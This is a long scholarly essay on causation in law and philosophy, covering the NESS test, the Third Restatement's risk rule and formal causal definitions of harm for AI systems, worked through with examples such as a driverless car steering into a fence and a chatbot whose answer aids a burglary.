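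Knobe and Shapiro's comparisons also require people to distinguish degrees of wrongdoing. In a study by Francis Shen and colleagues (2011), jury-eligible Americans mostly did this when they assigned punishments based on the mental states in the Model Penal Code, which many states use as a basis for their criminal law. But they did not distinguish between causing harm knowingly and causing it recklessly. This matters little for the medical cases, where courts mainly need to separate ordinary negligence from anything worse.

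### Explaining the doctrine and justifying it

Even if the model fitted every case, it would explain why judges decide proximate cause as they do without showing that they should. Summers points out that justifying the practice needs a further premise about what the law should do. The legal philosopher William Lucy has proposed that the law should track common sense whenever possible. Paul Robinson and John Darley gave a reason for a similar principle in criminal law. They thought people would be less willing to obey rules that conflicted with their sense of justice.

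Most researchers in the field claim less than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they usually treat agreement with ordinary concepts as, at most, a reason that others can outweigh. Some recommend departing from lay judgment. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, for example, regard the effect they found in judges as a bias that the law should try to remove.

Knobe and Shapiro give their own reason why the law should consider normality. A reasonable person can't guard against everything, so she considers the normal ways things might go. She keeps her distance from the car ahead because its driver may brake by mistake, but she doesn't bulletproof her own car even if she has to drive through a high-crime area. Requiring her to do so would be unfair, since it would shift the burden of serious wrongdoing onto people who did nothing wrong.

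This is a good argument, but it doesn't use the surveys. If the point is to decide which precautions we can fairly demand, a judge can ask that question directly, even if ordinary people would describe the causes differently. The argument also seems to favour the risk rule when the two theories disagree, since nobody would ask an adult to keep a handgun away from a child just to stop the child dropping it on someone's toe.

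Knobe and Shapiro make a stronger case when they defend judges' honesty. Realists hold that judges decide by their own sense of justice and only pretend to follow a rule. On Knobe and Shapiro's account, judges who appeal to causation do follow a rule, although applying it involves moral judgment. If this account is right, those judges are not pretending, but the rule could still be a bad one.

Summers is more worried about what else judges may adopt when they rely on common sense. The habit of substituting one kind of norm for another may be good enough for everyday purposes, but perhaps not for deciding who owes damages. And if Alicke's theory is right, a judge who relies on common sense may find that a defendant caused the harm because the judge already blames him, and then hold him liable on the basis of that finding. Many people would consider this an improper ground for liability, and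 Knobe and Shapiro's second premise is meant to exclude such circular reasoning.

Summers proposes that judges say which considerations influenced them. They would say whether someone violated a norm, whether that norm was descriptive or prescriptive, and, if prescriptive, whether it was moral or legal. A judge who thinks one of these shouldn't matter could then reject it openly. If a court says only that the answer is common sense, later courts can't tell which facts mattered. If the *Henningsen* court had said that it relied on the law against selling air rifles to children under sixteen, a later judge would have had some idea what to do when the buyer was seventeen.

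## The case for keeping norms out of causation

Summers wants judges to state which norms influenced their causal findings, but Richard Wright and Jane Stapleton want them to keep norms out of those findings altogether. On their view, a court should first settle whether the defendant's wrongful conduct contributed to the harm, which is a question of fact. It should then decide how far the defendant's liability should extend, and admit that this is a question of values. A judge who thinks a careless seller shouldn't have to pay can then say so without claiming that the seller didn't cause the injury.

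### Contribution first, responsibility afterwards

Wright and Puppe (2016) write in *Causation* that lawyers use "cause" both for anything that the laws of nature connect to the harm and for the contributing condition that seems most important. Jurors find the legal vocabulary confusing too. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright (2001) cites a study in which almost a quarter of the people interviewed misread "proximate cause", some as "approximate cause", and a quarter thought a "legal cause" was the opposite of an illegal one. Wright would rather ask whether the conduct contributed "in even the slightest way" to the result.

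Stapleton supports keeping norms out of causation but has suggested asking whether the conduct was historically involved in the outcome. Wright thinks this test reintroduces values, because historians include the factors they find significant, as Taylor and Trevor-Roper did. Stapleton's *Choosing what we mean by "causation" in the law* reserves the word "causation" for a single inquiry, which compares the actual world with a hypothetical one to see what role, if any, a given factor played.

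The merged fires in *Cook* show the advantage of separating causation from responsibility. The court held that the second fire superseded the railway's. On Wright's account, the railway's fire helped to destroy the property, whoever started the other one. The remaining question is whether a wrongdoer should pay for a loss that would have happened anyway through nobody's fault. Wright (2003) addresses it with the "no-worse-off" limitation, one of three limits on responsibility in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*. Courts that disagree about *Cook* are then disagreeing about fairness rather than about what the fires did.

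### The NESS test

To separate the questions, a court needs a test of contribution that works when the but-for test fails. Wright uses the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, a condition caused a result if and only if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it. Wright and Puppe credit Hart and Honoré with first applying this idea to particular events, in the same book that sets out the principle of abnormality.

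In the dry forest, the dropped match, the oxygen and the dry wood were all present and were together enough for a fire, even without the lightning. The oxygen and dry wood alone would not have been enough, so the match is a cause under Wright's test. The lightning is a cause by the same reasoning, with the lightning in the set instead of the match. Under Halpern's modified definition, each is only part of a cause, so Wright's test is closer to how courts describe the arsonist.

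The test also works when no single act was necessary or sufficient. Suppose three factories pollute a river, and the waste from any two would have been enough to kill the fish. No factory's waste was a but-for condition, but each was a necessary element of a sufficient pair.

Oxygen and the match both pass the test. Wright accepts this because he agrees with Mill that there is no scientific basis for calling one necessary element the cause and another a mere condition. If we want to single out the arsonist, we should do it when we assign responsibility.

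### Preemption and Beckers's repair

Wright and Puppe imagine a woman who drinks a lethal poison with no antidote and is beheaded while the poison is still spreading. Given the laws of nature, the poison guaranteed her death. But they argue that a set of conditions is causally sufficient only if every condition in the relevant causal law was actually met, and not all the conditions for death by poisoning were met.

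Halpern complains that definitions stated in English leave readers to work out what counts as a sufficient condition, or as part of one. In the preemption case where Sharon shot Victoria before the poisoned tea could kill her, the tea still seemed sufficient for Victoria's death. Wright can deny this by saying that the set of conditions lacked one, such as Victoria being alive when the poison took effect. But if we add that condition only because we already know that the shot killed her, the test is circular.

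Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, answers the complaint by treating structural equations as causal laws. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's own equation gives that result whatever values the other variables take. A cause can also work through a chain of such steps. Recall the equations for Victoria:

T = min(P, 1 − S)

D = max(S, T)

The shot, S = 1, is enough to make D = 1, so it is a cause. The poison could contribute to her death only by making T = 1, and T was actually 0, so the poison is not a cause. This result depends on including T in the model. If the model were only D = max(P, S), the poison would also count as a cause.

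In earlier work with Vennekens, Beckers had added a counterfactual requirement. An event had to be a NESS cause of the outcome, and its absence would not have been one. This gave the wrong answer in cases of preemption. If Sharon hadn't shot, T would have been min(1, 1) = 1, and Victoria would have died of the poison. Since S = 0 was necessary for the poison to work, Sharon's not shooting would also have been a NESS cause of the death, so her actual shot fails the requirement.

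Beckers fixes this by requiring only that the absence not cause the outcome by the same route. Sharon's shot kills Victoria directly, whereas not shooting would have killed her only through T, so the shot counts as a cause. Beckers calls the result a compromise between Wright's approach and the counterfactual one, though Wright told him he was sceptical of definitions built on structural equations.

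### The Third Restatement

By Wright and Puppe's count, the first two Restatements of torts mixed questions of fact and value for 75 years under the phrases "legal cause" and "substantial factor". The third uses "factual causation" for the question of fact and "scope of liability" for the question of value. Its section 29 contains the risk rule that Sebok invoked against Knobe and Shapiro, under which liability covers only harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (quoted in Garmisa 2021).

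The Iowa Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009) and dropped the label "proximate cause" (Sloven, 2015). Iowa factfinders must now ask whether the harm was among the foreseeable risks that would lead an observer to call the conduct negligent. Listing those risks requires first deciding what the defendant should have guarded against, so a prescriptive norm returns at this stage.

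The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies the rule as a test of culpability because a judge must decide how closely the harm done matches the harm that made the actor culpable. Suppose a man swings a stick to put out someone's left eye, but she turns her head and loses her right ear. More evidence about the blow won't settle whether losing an ear is close enough to losing an eye.

How the risk is described can also decide a case. *Hill ex rel. Hill v. Damm* (Iowa Court of Appeals, 2011) concerned a thirteen-year-old girl who was murdered after getting off at the wrong school bus stop. The trial judge directed a verdict for the bus company because he considered the murder outside the scope of the risk, and her parents appealed. The murder is within the scope if the relevant risk is that a child in the wrong place may meet someone dangerous, but not if it is that she may get lost or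 walk into traffic.

The rule also covers much of Hart and Honoré's second principle. In a case about an injured rescuer, the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts a lower court's view that even a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the scope of the risk. On this approach, as with the police in *Reeves*, the important question is what the defendant had to guard against, rather than whether the later act was free.

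Supporters of the separation disagree about how well the Restatement carries it out. Stapleton (2009) objects that its drafters never define "creating a risk", although the existence of a duty depends on it, and never explain how it relates to the risks that matter for breach and scope of liability. Wright argues that the decided cases don't fit the risk rule. His other two limits excuse a defendant if there was a superseding cause, or if the harm did not result from a foreseeable risk playing out before the danger had passed. Wright and Puppe describe a superseding cause as "highly unexpected". Wright therefore keeps abnormality in the law, but as a reason to limit responsibility rather than a condition for being a cause.

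### The philosophical argument against defaults

The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer make a parallel case about causal models. Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that a theory of actual causation shouldn't distinguish default values from deviant ones. Their argument has three premises:

1. Cases that seem to share the same equations do so only because someone has modelled one of them badly.
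2. Nobody has adequately defined a default.
3. Norms affect people's causal judgments through a bias, or by making some alternatives come to mind more easily, and not because causation itself depends on norms.

The example of the unneeded antidote supports the first premise. Adding one variable to the model was enough to stop the antidote from counting as a cause, without any judgment about what is normal.

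Defenders of defaults reply that no extra variable will separate the match from the oxygen, since the fire depends on both. But they assume that a theory of causation should separate them. Blanchard and Schaffer can say that both are causes and that people mention the match because it is more useful to mention, much as Harding and colleagues propose.

Halpern and Hitchcock's argument from the disagreement over the unwatered flowers is harder to answer this way. The critics could assign the philosophers different models, leaving the neighbour out of Beebee's. In *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, the philosopher Enno Fischer distinguishes two readings of the argument. It seems vulnerable to this adjustment as a claim about how people do reason, but is stronger as a claim about how they should represent their disagreement. Beebee accepts that the flowers would have lived if the neighbour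 had watered them, and a model without the neighbour can't express this. If both sides accept the same equation, any difference in their verdicts must have another source, which could be their definitions of causation instead of their defaults.

Considerable evidence supports the second premise. Halpern and Hitchcock accept many sources of normality and give no general rule for when these conflict, as when professors in a department always take pens despite a rule against it. Defenders of their account can point to Bear and Knobe's finding that people blend the average and the ideal into one idea of what is normal, and can add that a theory of a vague concept may reasonably be vague.

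This answer is adequate for a theory meant to describe how people talk, but less so for one meant to predict verdicts, because theorists can choose whichever norm gives the right verdict, as Knobe and Shapiro seemed to do with the suicide cases.

The third premise is about how to interpret the experiments. Breaking a rule draws attention to the alternative in which nobody broke it, which makes the rule-breaker's contribution easier to notice. If the experiments show only this effect on attention, building norms into a theory of causation would be like building common mistakes about probability into probability theory. Alicke's explanation in terms of blame would also support keeping norms out of the theory.

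Defenders answer that the effect is too orderly to be a mistake. It reverses when either factor alone is enough, as Icard and colleagues predicted, and it appears even with wires, which nobody blames. Hitchcock and Knobe also argue that judging causes this way could be useful, because an abnormal factor is often the best one to change to prevent the same thing from happening again.

But a habit of thought can be orderly and useful without revealing what causation is. Icard and colleagues explain the effect by what people readily imagine, and both sides can accept that mechanism. Some treat it as part of the ordinary concept of a cause, while others think it affects how people apply a concept that contains no norms. The ratings collected so far don't show which view is right. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against norms in the causal relation than against norms in the meaning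 of the word "cause", and a theorist can consistently hold that norms are part of the word's meaning but not part of the relation.

### Norm-free definitions and the standard cases

We can test how well definitions without defaults work by applying them to the equations already given. For the table, we assume that the models include the variables for whether the poison took effect and whether the antidote neutralised anything, and that any neighbour could have saved the flowers.

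| Case | But-for test | Halpern's modified definition | Beckers's counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry forest | neither match nor lightning | each is part of a cause | each is a cause |
| Victoria's death | neither shot nor poison | shot | shot |
| Unneeded antidote | nothing | assassin's restraint | assassin's restraint |
| Match and oxygen | both | both | both |
| Unwatered flowers | heat and every neighbour's omission | heat and every neighbour's omission | heat and every neighbour's omission |

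The two newer definitions handle overdetermination and preemption, which were the main reasons for abandoning the but-for test. In the last two rows, however, they select causes no better than the but-for test does. Anyone who wants a definition to match what people call causes would count this as a failure, though Wright would not.

Grading causes doesn't help if the grades ignore norms. Chockler and Halpern measure a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the dry forest, the match has a degree of 1/2, because we have to remove the lightning before the fire depends on the match. But when a fire needs both a match and oxygen, each has a degree of 1.

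Andreas and Günther (2022) handle overdetermination differently, starting with a model that contains the equations but no information about which events occurred. If adding the fact that the match was dropped is enough to derive a fire from the equation, the match is a cause. We never have to imagine the match absent, so we don't have to decide what would have replaced it.

Some philosophers still use defaults. In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Dmitri Gallow includes in every causal model a list of which values are default and which are deviant. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther regard Gallow's theory as the strongest rival to their own.

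### Where the norms go

Even when a definition of causation contains no norms, the choice of what to test with it in law depends on norms. Suppose a driver doing 38 miles an hour in a 30 zone hits a child who runs into the road. The car would have stopped in time only if it had been travelling at 33 or less.

Whether "driving at 38" was a but-for condition depends on what we imagine the driver doing instead. At 30 he would have stopped, but at 37 he would not. Wright and Puppe use this kind of uncertainty against counterfactual tests. They ask how fast a driver who was ten miles over the limit would otherwise have been going, or whether he would have been playing golf.

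Wright's answer is to test only the wrongful aspect of the conduct, which here is the excess speed. We can write the speed as

v = 30 + x

where x is the number of miles an hour over the limit, in this case 8. If x had been 0, the car would have stopped, so the excess contributed to the injury.

Now suppose the council had set the limit at 35. The same speed becomes

v = 35 + x

with x = 3. Without the excess, the car would have been doing 35 and would still have hit the child. The excess is no longer a but-for condition. It fails the NESS test as well, because the lawful part of the speed was already enough. The car, its speed and the child's movements are the same in both stories. Only the legal limit differs, and it has changed the answer to what was supposed to be a factual question.

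Wright partly anticipates this. In a footnote he grants that the norms defining wrongful conduct and legal injury "definitely shape the framing" of the inquiry, but insists that they come before it and that the inquiry itself is entirely empirical. He is right that the inquiry is empirical. Once we fix the limit, the answer depends on brakes and distances, and disapproval of the driver can't change it. In Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, by contrast, the driver's wrongdoing can still affect the verdict after everyone has agreed on the equations. But the finding that the court goes on to use is about a *breach*, so it already contains a legal standard.

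Choosing the wrongful aspect doesn't always settle the comparison either. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch*, a tree fell on a vehicle that was passing at that moment because it had been speeding. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that speeding was arguably not necessary for the collision, because almost any other speed, above or below the limit, would have avoided the tree. But if we compare the actual speed with the legal limit, the excess was necessary, because at the limit the tree would have missed the vehicle.

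The harm also needs a description. Wright and Puppe point out that if we describe an injury as "an injury to a person wearing a hat", the hat becomes a cause of it. They avoid this by testing only for causes of the properly described legal injury, and that description usually leaves out the exact time and place. Which injuries count in law depends partly on a judgment about which interests deserve protection.

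Outside law, the modeller makes similar choices when selecting variables. Halpern says there is no single right set, and that smoking can't be identified as a cause of someone's lung cancer in a model with no variable for it. He considers it an advantage that people must then argue about which model better represents the situation. Sometimes they can argue about facts, such as whether the poison took effect. But a modeller who includes the neighbour who promised to water the flowers, and leaves out everyone else in the street, has relied on the promise to choose the variables. The definition will then identify her omission as a cause but not the others', just as it would with a normality ranking. With a ranking, though, the modeller has to write down that keeping a promise is normal and watering a stranger's flowers is not, so critics can see and dispute the assumption.

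## Defaults in formal definitions of harm for AI systems

Two recent definitions of harm for AI systems also make the modeller write assumptions down. Each requires a default, though neither contains a normality ranking. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) note that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act referred to harm more than 25 times, and that people the Commission consulted had asked it to define the word.

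Philosophers had no agreed definition of harm. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the one they discuss most, an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. This is the but-for test applied to wellbeing, so it fails in cases of preemption. It also counts too much as harm. If Batman considers giving Robin his golf clubs but keeps them, Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him.

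### Outcomes below a default

Beckers and colleagues handle preemption by using Halpern's modified definition of actual cause, and they handle the golf clubs by adding a default. Their model has a variable O for the outcome, a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 for how good each outcome is for the person, and a default utility d. An act or event X = x harms the person if two conditions hold:

- H1: u(o) < d, so the actual outcome is worse than the default.
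- H2: there is an alternative x′ and an outcome o′ such that X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

It *strictly* harms the person if a further condition holds:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have happened under x′ without holding anything else fixed.

In the main example, Bob is riding in a driverless car when it detects a stationary car ahead. He would need ten seconds to take control, but the crash is eight seconds away. The system steers into the safety fence, and Bob is mildly injured. If it had done nothing, Bob's car would have hit the stationary car and he would have been injured much more severely.

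Let C be 1 if there is a stationary car, F be 1 if the system steers towards the fence, H be 1 if it hits the fence and K be 1 if it hits the stationary car:

F = C

H = F

K = min(C, 1 − H)

Bob's utility is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stationary car and 1 if it hits neither. In the actual case, C, F and H are all 1, K is 0, and Bob's utility is 0.5.

Suppose the default is that Bob is unhurt, so d = 1. H1 holds because 0.5 < 1. For H2, we set F to 0 and hold K at its actual value of 0. The car then hits nothing, so Bob's utility is 1. Steering into the fence therefore caused a mild injury rather than none, and the system harmed Bob. But if we set F to 0 and hold nothing fixed, K becomes 1 and his utility falls to 0. H3 would require 0.5 ≤ 0, so the system did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer can say that its car harmed Bob but was justified.

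Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. To represent this, we let F take a third value, 2, for alerting him. If he is right, F = 2 gives a utility of 1 without holding anything fixed, and the system strictly harmed him.

The equations don't specify the default or the list of options. If we thought a passenger in such an emergency could expect no better than a mild injury, d would be 0.5 and there would be no harm. The list of options matters because the manufacturer built the system with only two actions for such emergencies, so a model of the system as built leaves out the option Bob complains about. A court that accepted this model would let manufacturers avoid findings of strict harm by giving their cars fewer options.

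### The tip and the golf clubs

In some examples, the verdict depends only on the default. Suppose Batman decides not to tip his waiter, who gets a tip only if Batman leaves one. H2 holds because Batman's decision caused the waiter to go without a tip. In the United States, where waiters almost always get tips and depend on them, Beckers and colleagues take getting a tip as the default, so H1 also holds and Batman harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so H1 fails and Batman did not harm the waiter.

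The golf clubs example has the same equation. Robin is not entitled to expect clubs, so the default is that he gets none, and Batman does not harm him by not giving him any. But if Robin has long been Batman's caddy and has received a set at the start of every season, Beckers and colleagues think the default could plausibly be that he gets one.

The word "expect" covers both kinds of norm here. Americans usually tip, and many also think customers should. The caddy has received many gifts in the past but perhaps has no right to the next one. If most customers in a town stopped tipping but still believed they should tip, we could not tell from the definition which default to use.

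Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They say that many factors can bear on it, that reasonable people can disagree about it, and that this flexibility is an advantage. For example, people disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain harms the patient, and we can represent them as using different defaults. We can do the same for a dispute over an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one operable tumour. The family and the hospital may agree that a human would probably have spotted the tumour, but disagree about what the patient could expect.

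### Why the default can't replace a ranking

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a story about an officer and two soldiers to explain why they add no normality ranking. One soldier obeys orders, and the other is a spy who does the opposite, so the victim dies whether or not the officer orders them to shoot. It sounds right to say that the officer caused the death if he gives the order, but much less plausible if he doesn't. They grant that a norm could separate the two cases, but set the problem aside because it concerns causation in general, not harm specifically.

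The default utility can't replace the normality ranking, because it applies to outcomes and not to their causes. When a house burns down, the owner's utility falls below the default. The match and the oxygen were both but-for causes of the fire, so both count as having harmed the owner. Likewise, if the default is that a homeowner's flowers live, then every neighbour who could have watered them counts as having harmed her, including those who never promised to.

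### Probabilities and several people

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure how much harm an act caused, compared with an alternative outcome o′:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

If several alternatives qualify, the harm is the largest figure that any of them gives. Because the calculation uses the lower of d and u(o′), nobody counts as harmed by missing something that was never possible. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, a tip's utility is its size in dollars divided by 100, and the default is the customary $20, so d = 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash and can't tip any other way. She does no harm if she leaves all $5, but if she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

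When an act's outcome is uncertain, we can calculate its expected harm by averaging the harm in each possible situation, weighted by probability. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores full health with probability 0.99 and kills with probability 0.01. With full health as the default, the medicine's expected harm is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, because surgery would usually have been better. The surgery's expected harm is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The paper's own figures for this case differ somewhat, but they also make surgery the less harmful choice. If the patient has grown used to the medicine and we lower the default to 0.5, the medicine does no harm, while the surgery's expected harm stays at 0.005. A system that minimised expected harm would then switch from surgery to medicine solely because the default had changed.

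Choosing the option with the lowest expected harm doesn't always match what people want. If driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of death per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk, the slower speed has the lower expected harm, but most people might still prefer the faster one after hearing the figures. Beckers and colleagues can match this preference by replacing each probability with a weight, and giving a one-in-two-million chance a weight of zero. In the conference version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern suggest that people may accept higher risks from activities they regard as part of normal life, which would bring normality back into the calculation as a reason to give those risks less weight.

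They say that policymakers will have to weigh how people treat risks against how they should treat them. A manufacturer would find it hard to justify using the zero weight, because the faster setting would kill about 500 more people over a billion trips and the calculation would count none of those deaths.

The simplest way to measure the harm of a policy that affects many people is to add up everyone's harm, which assumes that a unit of harm to one person equals a unit to another. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty if some group's average harm exceeds the population's average by more than a threshold. Someone has to choose the groups, the penalty and the threshold in advance.

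They also use defaults to explain why a hospital shouldn't kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and give his organs to five dying patients. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, they say, taking his organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. But this explanation works only if dying of their illnesses counts as the patients' default. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, the default for a man who dies of a heart attack is being alive. With that default, sparing Billy harms all five patients.

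### Comparing an act with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, attach the default to the act instead. The modeller picks a default action ā, and the harm done by action a is the expected loss compared with ā. Leaving out background facts about the person, the formula is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

Here y is the actual outcome, and y* is an outcome the default action might have produced for the same person. We add up the losses over all values of y*, each weighted by its probability. The max stops one patient's gain from cancelling another patient's loss.

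Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so a system that compares only survival rates would rank them equally. The researchers say that doctors nevertheless favour treatment 1.

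To calculate harm, we need to know how the same patient would have done under each option. Richens and colleagues assume that half of the patients would recover untreated, 40% don't respond to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2, and that these three traits are independent. If survival has utility 1 and death 0, the expected harm of an action is the share of patients who die under it but would have survived under the default.

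When the default is no treatment, treatment 1 does no harm, because anyone who dies under it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the default is treatment 1, the harm of treatment 2 rises to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because 80% of the allergic patients would have survived under treatment 1. Withholding treatment then harms the patients who needed treatment 1 and would have responded to it, so its harm is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

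Beckers and colleagues analyse the same treatments with survival as the default utility. They get 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.20 for treatment 2, and the same assumptions imply 0.46 for withholding treatment.

| Action | Richens and colleagues, default: no treatment | Richens and colleagues, default: treatment 1 | Beckers and colleagues, default: survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
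| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The figures in the last column are higher because Beckers and colleagues compare each action with every alternative. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die under it but would have survived under treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including the 4% of all patients who would have died whatever the doctor did, because it killed them before the disease could. A but-for test would leave out that 4%, giving both treatments 0.16. On this analysis, treatment 2 is more harmful only because it kills some patients who were going to die anyway, which seems an unlikely reason for doctors to avoid it. Richens and colleagues give the more natural reason, that treatment 2 kills people who would have recovered without it.

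### Harm in an AI system's decisions

Richens and colleagues don't want a system to minimise harm alone. They have it maximise

V = U − λh

where λ is how averse to harm the system is. They applied this to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a zero dose as the default. In their model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

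They also consider systems whose objective depends only on actions and outcomes, not on what would have happened otherwise. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any such objective there is some change in circumstances after which the system may choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains. A company could therefore penalise deaths under treatment 2 during training and still get a system that causes avoidable harm in other circumstances.

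Beckers and colleagues object that with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so withholding treatment looks better than treatment 2. This is a fair objection to minimising h, but whether it applies to maximising V depends on λ. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.10λ and withholding treatment scores 0.5, so the system withholds treatment only if λ is above 3. The result changes if the guidelines call for treatment 1, which has run out, and we keep it as the default. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.16λ and withholding treatment scores 0.5 − 0.30λ, so treatment 2 scores higher however averse to harm the system is. The default therefore determines whether a system with λ above 3 treats the patient.

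Richens and colleagues let whoever asks about the harm choose the default action, and say that the context usually implies it. If a doctor had a duty to give treatment 1 but gave nothing, they compare her inaction with treatment 1. If a passer-by with no duty to help did nothing, the default is doing nothing, so he caused no harm. But if a doctor follows guidelines that call for treatment 2 and the patient dies of an allergy to it, they compare treatment 2 with no treatment, because the question is about the drug's effect.

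So a duty sets the default in one case and is deliberately ignored in another. The method has an advantage over a default utility because it can distinguish between people who contributed to the same outcome. The default action is watering for the neighbour who promised to water the flowers, and not watering for everyone else in the street. Under these defaults, she harmed the homeowner and the others did not. Halpern and Hitchcock got the same result from a normality ranking.

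### Objections and replies

The two groups have criticised each other in successive papers. Beckers and colleagues say that if a doctor prescribes a standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But prescribing it is also the obvious default action, so comparing what the doctor did with the default shows no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline for comparison and doesn't imply approval, so one can choose a different default. Beckers and colleagues answer that a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one. Their complaint is reasonable, but they don't say what determines their own default utility either.

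Richens and colleagues describe a soldier who is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, but if we imagine a rescue and hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, the soldier lives. The officer's inaction is therefore a cause of the death, and it satisfies all three conditions for strict harm. Richens and colleagues think the officer merely failed to benefit the soldier. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a more complicated version of the officer and the spy, which they set aside.

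Halpern and Hitchcock's normality clause would rule out this witness world, because in it the first sharpshooter breaks his own rule. But the witness in the driverless car example also breaks an equation, since the car neither steers away from the obstacle nor hits it. The clause would therefore remove the finding that the system harmed Bob. Worse, it would remove the solution to preemption, because the witness for Sharon's shot breaks an equation in the same way.

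The two groups also disagree about a theft. A thief takes money from a man, and a sympathetic colleague replaces it. The man ends up no worse off than the default, so H1 fails and, under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the theft did not harm him. Richens and colleagues say that stealing is harmful whether or not someone else makes up the loss. Beckers and colleagues reply that this confuses harm with blame, and that harm is morally neutral, since even a forest fire can harm people. Their definition doesn't assign blame, but it does rely on a view of what people are entitled to expect, because they set the waiter's default by a local custom.

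A more practical objection is that checking for harm under H2 means searching through many alternatives and many sets of facts to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues point out that this search is impossible for their drug model, in which the dose can take any value. Beckers and colleagues expect most policy questions to need only a few variables. Woydt and colleagues' algorithm gives that expectation some support because it works on small models, but it doesn't solve the search for continuous doses.

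The debate has continued. The current version of *Quantifying Harm*, which records Halpern's death in February 2026, relates the two treatments to a dispute about harm in precision medicine. It still uses a default chosen separately for each example.

### Deliberate misuse

The published example closest to misuse of an AI system is another story about golf clubs. Batman keeps his clubs, as he has every right to do, not knowing that Eve plans to rob Robin. Eve robs Robin, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Eve obviously harmed Robin, so the default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Batman's keeping the clubs also satisfies H1 and H2. Richens and colleagues count this against the definition. Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harmed Robin but say this doesn't make him blameworthy.

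Now suppose that a system supplies something instead of withholding it. A user asks a chatbot how a common burglar alarm is wired, gets a correct answer and uses it to burgle a neighbour. Let S be 1 if the chatbot answers, W be 1 if the user is willing to commit the burglary and B be 1 if it happens:

B = min(S, W)

The chatbot strictly harmed the neighbour under Beckers and colleagues' definition, because her default is not being burgled and the burglary would not have happened without the answer. It also harmed her under Richens and colleagues' definition if the default action is refusing to answer. The equation is the same as for the bracken fire. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, the burglar's voluntary act would displace the chatbot's answer as the cause.

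Neither kind of default can express this principle. Lowering the neighbour's default utility enough to clear the chatbot would also clear the burglar. Making "answer the question" the default action clears only the chatbot, but it would still clear the chatbot if an honest homeowner followed the same answer and got an electric shock, where no later wrongdoer breaks the chain of causation. A default action is chosen for the chatbot's act, so it can't depend on whether an accident or a crime follows.

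A longer version of Richens and colleagues' definition comes closer. It lets the modeller ignore chosen causal paths, and they suggest ignoring paths through other people's acts when we want to know how harmful an act is in itself. Suppose we add a variable M for the user's decision to break in, with M = min(S, W) and B = M. If we ignore the link from S to M, M stays at 1 even when we imagine the chatbot refusing, so the burglary still happens and the chatbot's harm is 0. This formally breaks the chain of causation, but the modeller can do it only if the user's act has its own variable.

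Removing the path through the user's act also ignores most of the legal questions about an intervening act, since the path disappears whether the user is a burglar, a frightened child or someone whom the chatbot has deceived. And the modeller decides when to remove it. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who steals $1 from a man, and so prevents a second thief from taking $2, with a woman who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The equations are the same in both cases, so treating them differently requires a moral judgment about which consequences should count. Richens and colleagues remove the path through the other wrongdoer's act in the robbery, so the thief did harm. They keep it in the shooting, because preventing the torture was the woman's reason for firing, so she did no harm.

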